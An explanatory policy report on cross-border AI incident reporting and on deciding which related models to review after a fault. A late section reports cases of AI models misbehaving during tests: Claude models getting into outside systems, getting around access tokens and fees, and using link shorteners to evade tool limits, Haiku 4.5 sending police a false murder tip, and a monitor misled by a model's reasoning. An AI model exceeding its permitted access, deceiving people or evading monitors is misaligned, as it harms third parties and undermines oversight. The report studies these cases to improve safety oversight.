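There are only slight signs that they did. The Amsterdam judgment mentions the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), which announced an investigation and described the risks as apparently real. The stronger evidence came from the foundation Offlimits. On 9 March, it used Grok to make a video of a real man undressing, the same day the companies' lawyers repeated in writing that Grok did not permit such images.

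The Canadian commissioner relied on the companies' submissions and on public sources, including news reports and the nonprofits' estimates. The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits draw heavily on investigative journalism, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The clearest official cooperation was inside the EU, where the Commission worked with the Irish media regulator because X's European headquarters is in Ireland, as RTÉ reported.

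Canada's work may be more useful to other countries. The commissioner cannot issue orders, and the companies refused his request to suspend Grok Imagine. But they agreed to annual outside audits covering @Grok, the chat inside X, and the separate app and website. If Canada shared the results, a regulator elsewhere could look up the findings for the version its residents use.

The case also shows that deployments of the same model can differ in how dangerous they are. xAI had not done a separate privacy assessment of @Grok because it considered the account only another way to reach existing services. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok published its images to everyone who could see the thread and most of the known problems had involved that account.

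### How drug and device rules treat foreign events

The 15-day American deadline for reporting serious, unexpected drug reactions applies to reactions abroad as well as in the United States. "Unexpected" means the reaction is missing from the drug's current American label, so doctors elsewhere may have known about it for years. In draft guidance from 2001, the FDA asked companies to match foreign and American products by active ingredient, even if the dose, the other ingredients or the approved use differed. The EU's deadline for serious reactions also covers those outside the EU, but companies must report milder ones only if they happen inside it.

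The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report certain corrective actions as well as serious incidents. Under Article 87, a company that takes corrective action outside the EU to prevent serious incidents must report it to EU authorities if it also sells the device in the EU, unless the reason for the action is limited to the device sold in the foreign country. For example, a manufacturer would have to report replacing a faulty sensor in Brazil if its European devices had the same sensor, but not removing a plug that fitted only Brazilian sockets.

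The drug rule can give earlier warning because nobody has to decide that the product is at fault, but it also produces many reports of reactions that the drug did not cause. The device rule, like the American rule on foreign vehicle recalls, produces fewer and better-founded reports, but a company that takes no action abroad does not have to report anything. In Grok's case, a rule like the one for drugs could have required reports from late December, while one like the device rule would have applied from 8 January, when xAI first restricted @Grok.

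The device rule already covers some AI products, because software can legally be a medical device. If the contractor's prescribing tool were one and the contractor sold it in France, the contractor would have to tell EU authorities about any correction it made to the same tool for a clinic in Canada.

### Whether AI law has an equivalent

Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, does not yet apply. It would require providers to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it happened, so an overdose in Canada would not need a report in France. The overdose could still have consequences in France, because the provider would have to correct a product that it has reason to think breaks the Act.

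The Act's rule for systemic-risk models and California's SB 53 do not specify where an incident must take place, so a developer that sells one model worldwide would be unwise to ignore a disaster overseas. But neither law requires a developer to report that a foreign government has banned its model, or that the developer itself has restricted the model in another country. A device maker might have had to disclose a restriction like X's country-by-country block.

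### How authorities share AI reports

The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework would make governments' reports easier to compare, but it is voluntary and does not require authorities to share reports with each other. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news coverage. The monitor's entry on the Amsterdam ruling, *Dutch Court Bans Grok AI's Nude Image Generation After Harmful Outputs* (2026), is an AI-generated summary that would help an official in another country find the case but not repeat the test.

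EU countries have firmer arrangements with one another. A national authority that receives a report under Article 73 must notify the Commission immediately. Article 79 goes further:

1. A national authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act, and that the problem extends beyond its own country.
2. It informs the Commission and the other member states.
3. If the company does not correct the system, the authority restricts or withdraws it and tells the others.
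4. If no member state or the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must take suitable measures too. For practices that the Act bans outright, the limit is 30 days.

This is close to an automatic trigger. It is easier to justify inside the EU than worldwide, because all the authorities there apply the same Act and any of them can object.

Outside the EU, the closest thing to a common body is a network of government AI institutes that nine countries and the EU formed in November 2024. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members set it up to work on research and testing methods, not to exchange companies' incident reports. Several of the institutes, including the British and American ones, have no legal power to demand such reports.

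In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding which events need international attention. The criteria sort incidents into those that need a coordinated response, those that other countries should hear about, and those that need neither. Under these criteria, other countries should hear about a near miss if it reveals a failure that could affect other systems or countries. For the worst dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, Gomez and colleagues would not wait for confirmed harm. They borrow this approach from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

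They tried the criteria on ten incidents, and the Grok case qualified for a coordinated response only when they grouped the images. One image might score 2 or 3 on their five-point severity scale. The paper is inconsistent about the score for the group, giving it a 4 or 5 in one place and no more than a 3 in any single category of harm in another. This suggests that the scale needs work before governments rely on it.

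### Secrecy, definitions and duplicates

Confidentiality limits what authorities can share with other countries. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if an agreement protects it. SB 53 lets California officials send incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign authorities. A short notice giving the model's version, the behaviour and the conditions for reproducing it would be easier to share than a full report, because it need not contain trade secrets.

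Conflicting definitions are a second obstacle. Australia's online safety regulator reviewed examples of Grok images involving children and concluded that they did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. Another country might have classified the same images differently. The OECD's definition of an AI incident includes breaches of labour and intellectual property law, which the EU's definition of a serious incident does not mention. Governments can narrow these gaps. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York dropped its own draft definition and adopted California's.

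Sharing also creates duplicates. In the EU alone, the Commission, Irish and French authorities and a Dutch court dealt with Grok under different laws. If each sent its file to a common database, one episode could appear as four incidents. A shared identifier for the event would prevent this, provided each body also recorded which version of the product it had examined.

A government can withhold a report from other countries on national security grounds. Gomez and colleagues leave military incidents out of their scheme, as existing rules generally do. But an army may run a variant of a commercial model, and a fault first noticed there could also be in a hospital's copy. Reports on weapons or hacking could also help an attacker if they include instructions for reproducing the failure. Governments could share those instructions with a few allies and send everyone else a warning without them.

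### The case against automatic triggers

The strongest reason not to count every foreign incident locally is that countries prohibit different things. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan. In many countries, mocking a president is legal, and a chatbot that refused to do it would seem more faulty than one that agreed. If a ban in one country opened a case in all the others, any government could export its speech law, and a developer might apply the strictest law everywhere to avoid the paperwork.

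Automatic triggers based on cross-border spread could also go off all the time, because some harms, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users' mental health, are continuous and worldwide. Gomez and colleagues, who raise this problem, suggest responding instead to unusual changes in the rate or severity of harm.

The exception in the EU device rule could also handle speech law. A company would not have to report a foreign restriction if the reason for it was limited to that country. But the company would have an incentive to call every problem local, much as Ford blamed conditions abroad for its tire failures, so authorities would need to see the reason and be able to reject it.

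One check is whether the model broke its developer's own rules. xAI's terms prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, so many of the January images were failures by the company's own standard, even where they were legal. A joke about a president would not usually break such rules. The Turkish complaint still deserved attention in other countries, because Grok was also posting praise of Hitler that week. xAI apologised for those posts and blamed a faulty update.

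## What should trigger a review of related models?

A review should start from whatever might have carried the fault, such as a filter, a dataset or the base weights, and cover the models that share it. The level of suspicion needed to trigger a review depends on how much harm a missed fault could do and how much effort checking would take. A model's name, ancestry, retraining history and test scores are easier to look up and can narrow the search, but none of them reliably identifies the faulty models.

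### Five ways to choose the models

Suppose the contractor's clinic letters caused the methotrexate error, and a pharmacy chain bought the same letters and used them to fine-tune a different base model. The table shows how five tests would perform.

| Test | Models it would select | Faulty models it could miss | Sound models it could include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name or developer | The contractor's products | The pharmacy chain's model | Products the contractor trained on other data |
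| Shared ancestor | Every derivative of the hospital's base model | The pharmacy chain's model | Nearly all the other derivatives |
| Little retraining since a shared ancestor | Lightly retrained derivatives of that base | The pharmacy chain's model | Most of those derivatives |
| Similar test results | Models with similar medical exam scores | Faulty models with higher or lower scores | Sound models with similar scores |
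| Shared component | Every model trained on the letters | Models whose makers kept no record of their data | Models that did not pick up the error |

The quickest way to identify related models is by company name. This works well for hosting faults, because a problem with one company's servers can degrade several of its models at once. But it would have missed the link between Cursor's Composer 2 and its base model, Kimi K2.5, which has a different name and developer. Versions with the same name can also behave differently. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol involved in the Hugging Face break-in had fewer safeguards than the one customers use.

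Far too many models share an ancestor for anyone to review them all. Qwen alone has 151,448 derivatives, and reviewing them at an assumed $50,000 each would cost about $7.6 billion. Shared ancestry is therefore a better reason to send a warning than to order a full review.

The amount of retraining can raise or lower an estimate of a model's risk, but it is a poor reason for a regulator to leave a model off the list. Heavy retraining removes some faults and leaves others, and even a very light fine-tune can weaken a model's refusals.

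Similar test results can trigger a review of models with no common ancestor, and the EU's safe-reference rule already uses such results to decide how much work a new model needs. However, general scores can miss the fault. For example, a compressed model can keep its exam accuracy but refuse fewer harmful requests. A test for the fault itself would be much more informative, but running it would already be the start of a review.

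### Following the component

Which models need checking depends on the suspected source. Suppose the letters were fine, and the contractor had bought a privacy filter that deletes dates from answers. The model wrote "15 mg weekly", the filter removed "weekly", and the doctor assumed a daily dose. Every product with that version of the filter needs checking, including products built on unrelated models. The second contractor's model, which was fine-tuned from the same base but doesn't use the filter, can be checked later.

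If the error was in the base weights, the second contractor moves to the top of the list, along with anyone who trained a student model on the base model's answers. The filter company's other customers come off the list.

Gomez and colleagues describe a real case where the common source was text. A network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, planted false stories for AI developers to collect as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten major chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time. A review of one chatbot's ancestors and descendants would have missed most of the others.

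The weakness of the component test is that nobody knows the source on the day of the overdose. Investigators can handle this by listing every plausible source and crossing each one off when a test rules it out. They also need records of who uses each component. US vehicle regulators dropped a component test largely because carmakers said they could not track so many parts, but software can record a filter's version or a dataset's hash automatically.

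Base weights are the hardest component to check for in other models, because nobody can isolate the part that produces "daily". When reviewers suspect a fault in the weights, they have to rely on shared ancestry instead. Some faults also occur only when two components are combined. For example, the privacy filter might do no harm to a model that writes "every Monday and no other day" in a form the filter doesn't recognise.

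### Which incidents deserve the effort

A regulator also has to decide which incidents to follow up at all. The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose for international attention are the most developed attempt at this for AI. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Did AI help cause the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Do existing rules exclude the event, as they often do for military uses?
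3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents in a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
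7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries?

The criteria on shared causes and near misses matter most for related models. A shared root cause can be technical, contextual or related to the model's capabilities, and each type has a different time window. Researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents.

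| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries should coordinate (5) | State-backed hackers' use of Claude Code; Grok's sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm linked to chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; the websites that planted false stories |
| Alert: countries should share information (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
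| Discard: no international response (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India; reported military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Grouping changed the result for both the psychological harm and Grok's deepfakes. Moltbook met the near-miss criterion. Security researchers got into its database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm had occurred, but an attacker with the same access could have caused much more.

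The discarded cases are harder to judge. Military targeting was out of scope. In the school shooting, the chatbot was a possible source of warning rather than a cause. The ricin plot failed the first question because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Discarding the ricin plot may be right for an international alarm, but an AI company could still have checked its logs with little effort.

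These results show how the criteria work more than how accurate they are. Gomez and colleagues both chose and judged the incidents, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Without an independent list of incidents that deserved escalation, no one can calculate how many incidents the criteria miss or flag needlessly.

The criteria also do not specify which models to check. The 27 possible factors the researchers considered did not include lineage. They left out the deployment environment because no other industry they studied uses it in a first assessment, although AI faults often come from a host, a prompt or a filter. Nobody had identified the model behind the coding agent, so an alert could not have specified whose models to review.

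### Adding up incidents with one cause

The idea of grouping incidents comes partly from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. Firms must report major incidents, which they identify partly by measurable thresholds. The thresholds Gomez and colleagues list include affecting more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasting over 24 hours, and costing more than €100,000.

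A series of small failures could stay below every threshold. The detailed rules under DORA therefore treat recurring incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month.

Suppose a faulty update takes down a bank's payment app in March and again in May. Each failure affects a different 6% of customers and costs €60,000. Neither failure exceeds the threshold for customers or cost, but together they affect 12% of customers and cost €120,000, which exceeds both thresholds.

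The word "apparent" makes the rule usable because the bank can add up its failures before proving their cause. A similar rule for AI could group dosing errors as soon as they appeared to come from one file. California's SB 53 has no such provision, and Gomez and colleagues point out that the law assesses harm from "a single incident".

DORA would need one large change to work for AI models. Each bank adds up its own failures, but if each of the contractor's twelve clinics had one minor overdose, no clinic would have more than one to count. The contractor or a regulator would have to add them up instead, so clinics would have to send in events too small to report individually. Even then, the rule would cover only failures that had already happened, and no one would be required to test a related model that had not yet failed.

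### Comparing the benefit with the cost

A simple rule for deciding whether to check a particular relative is to review it if

p × e × L > C,

where:

- p is the chance that the relative has the fault;
- e is the chance that a review would prevent the harm if the fault is there;
- L is the loss that the fault would otherwise cause;
- C is the cost of the review.

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the smallest p that justifies a review. With invented values of e = 0.5, L = $2 million and C = $50,000,

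p > 50,000 / (0.5 × 2,000,000) = 5%.

At exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 such reviews would find nothing, but the reviews would still break even on average. The threshold changes in proportion to the severity of the harm, as the table shows for the same e and C.

| Loss if nobody finds the fault | Review is worthwhile above |
|---|---|
| $200,000 | 50% |
| $2 million | 5% |
| $20 million | 0.5% |
| $200 million | 0.05% |

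If the possible loss is below $100,000, this review isn't worth its cost, even when the fault is certain. Replacing the model or tolerating the error would be cheaper.

Reviewers seldom know p. Experiments on inheritance measure how closely models resemble one another, usually on traits researchers chose for convenience, and none gives the chance that a sibling fine-tune will get a methotrexate dose wrong. A reviewer may only be able to narrow p to between 1% and 20%.

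A range can be enough to decide. For a loss of $20 million, the whole range is above the 0.5% threshold, so the reviewer should go ahead. For a loss of $200,000, the whole range is below 50%, so a full review can wait for more evidence. Only the $2 million case is unclear, and a cheap test can help there. If p is 10%, and a short set of questions catches 90% of faulty models but also flags 10% of sound ones, a model that fails has a 50% chance of having the fault. A model that passes has about a 1.2% chance, well below the 5% threshold.

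The rule also supports acting on weak evidence when the possible harm is extreme. This is the reasoning behind escalating cases where a model helped with biological weapons before anyone is hurt, but it fits less well with asking first whether AI was involved. If L is large enough, even a small chance that a model helped is a good reason to look, so an assessor should not set the case aside just because nobody has confirmed the model's role.

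Whoever decides whether to run a review may not bear the loss from skipping it. The contractor would pay the $50,000 for the review, while most of the $2 million loss would fall on patients and hospitals. If the contractor expected to pay only $200,000 in compensation, it would not run a review until p passed 50%. The economic argument for making some reviews compulsory is that the contractor would bear only part of the loss.

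### The hospital's related models

The eleven clinics that run the hospital's exact file need no calculation, and the contractor should tell them at once. Three other relatives are less clear:

- an 8-bit copy of the same fine-tune, which the contractor is about to deliver to a new clinic;
- the second contractor's fine-tune of the same base model, trained on different letters;
- a small model in a phone app, which a start-up distilled from the base model's answers.

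The 8-bit copy is cheap to check and easy to hold back, so suppose C = $5,000, e = 0.8 and L = $2 million. The second contractor's model has the values from the earlier example. The app has more users but less reliable updates, so L = $5 million, e = 0.3 and C = $50,000. The table adds made-up estimates of p before and after someone tests the base model and the contractor's fine-tune at full precision and at 4 bits.

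| Relative | Review above | p before any test | p if the base model fails | p if the fine-tune fails at full precision but the base passes | p if only the 4-bit file fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | 0.3% | 60% | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Second contractor's fine-tune | 5% | 10% | 60% | 1% | 1% |
| Distilled model | 3.3% | 2% | 12% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The 8-bit copy warrants a review whatever the tests show. The second contractor's model warrants one at first, but not if the base model passes. The distilled model starts below its threshold for review and rises above it only if the base model fails. Testing the base model first therefore makes sense, because the result determines whether to review the second contractor's model and the distilled one.

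A smaller check can be sensible when a full review isn't. Testing the phone app with 1,000 dosing questions might cost $500. Even if p is 2% and e drops to 0.2, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.2 × $5 million = $20,000.

### Anthropic's look-back

One developer's failure can trigger a review of another developer's models. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic searched for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and widened the search twice by September. A search limited to models that share ancestry with OpenAI's would not have included any Claude model.

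| When | Records searched | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests | Three incidents in which Claude got into outside systems |
| August | Test transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts, with 9.2 million flagged for closer reading | The same four incidents and nothing else as serious |

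The August discovery was partly luck. Anthropic came across the missing transcripts about seven months after the January incident, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

The four incidents involved four models: early Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. The same outside partner built all the tests, and a mistake in the setup left internet access open, although Claude's instructions said there was none. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, so any model tested in that setup would be worth checking.

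By September, Anthropic had also identified faults in the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task even when it could cause harm. This meant a different group of related models needed review, so Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer models about 30%, though the rates might differ on real systems. Anthropic never found a single root cause, but it learned that the newer models still had the problem.

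Using related models for checking had a drawback. Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. In separate tests, a monitor that read models' written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

Anthropic published the less serious cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). They came from a review of model activity that began in July, according to the Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. Claude had run commands on an outside server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, got around access tokens and fees to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. The models included Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5.

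In the best-known case, Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and on 18 July it sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Any other model working under those instructions would have been worth checking, whatever its ancestry.

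Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Haiku sent it. It notified the police on 7 October according to news reports, or 8 October according to its own note. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of the delay occurred before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a strict reporting deadline would have shortened it by nine or ten days at most, while earlier detection could have shortened it by ten weeks.

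Anthropic's fixes covered more than the models that had misbehaved. It switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations and built tools that blocked every described case in its tests. Its August account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes an automatic check that stops a model's attempt to leave its test environment before the action runs. Controls like these protect against a shared fault even when nobody knows which models have it.

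### Objections to triggers

Reviewers who find nothing 19 times out of 20 may stop looking carefully. In the decision rule, this alert fatigue lowers e. If e fell from 0.5 to 0.25 in the earlier example, the threshold would double to 10%, and some reviews would no longer be worthwhile.

Reproducing a fault before sending a wider alert would reduce false alarms, but it can take many attempts. If a model gives the wrong dose 3% of the time, 20 attempts have a 54% chance of missing the error, while 100 attempts have about a 5% chance. The eleven clinics with the same file should get a warning immediately, without waiting for these tests. The second contractor can reasonably wait a day or two for the result.

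Duplicate reports can add useful details. Wei and Heim cite a study of wildlife collisions with American aircraft in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the main database and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources. Similarly, a second clinic's report might include the model's precision when the first clinic's report left it out.

A $50,000 review could cost a small company more than its product earns. Tiered duties would help. Every seller of a derivative could be required to pass on warnings and run a short test supplied by the base model's developer, and only products that could do serious harm would need a full review. The International Atomic Energy Agency's separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors are a loose precedent. The tiers should depend more on the product's use than on the company's size, because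 the hospital's contractor is small but its product recommends drug doses.

Disclosure can also help attackers. This matters little for a dosing error, but a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish, especially if copies with open weights will never get a fix. A first notice could give the affected versions and a temporary precaution but leave out the prompt. In October, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Other developers cannot repeat a test without the withheld details, so they need a private way to get them.

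Fear of liability may be the hardest objection to answer, because it discourages voluntary reports. Relying on developers' goodwill is also risky, because they usually see a danger first and, as Gomez and colleagues argue, have the least incentive to report it.

A compulsory but confidential first notice could address both problems. The company would name the version, the suspected component and the customers who have it, and the law would prevent anyone from using the notice itself as evidence of fault. Courts could still use the logs, test results and medical records, so an injured patient would lose little. The protection should end if the company knew about the fault and delayed the notice, since otherwise it could wait to report until a lawsuit seemed likely.
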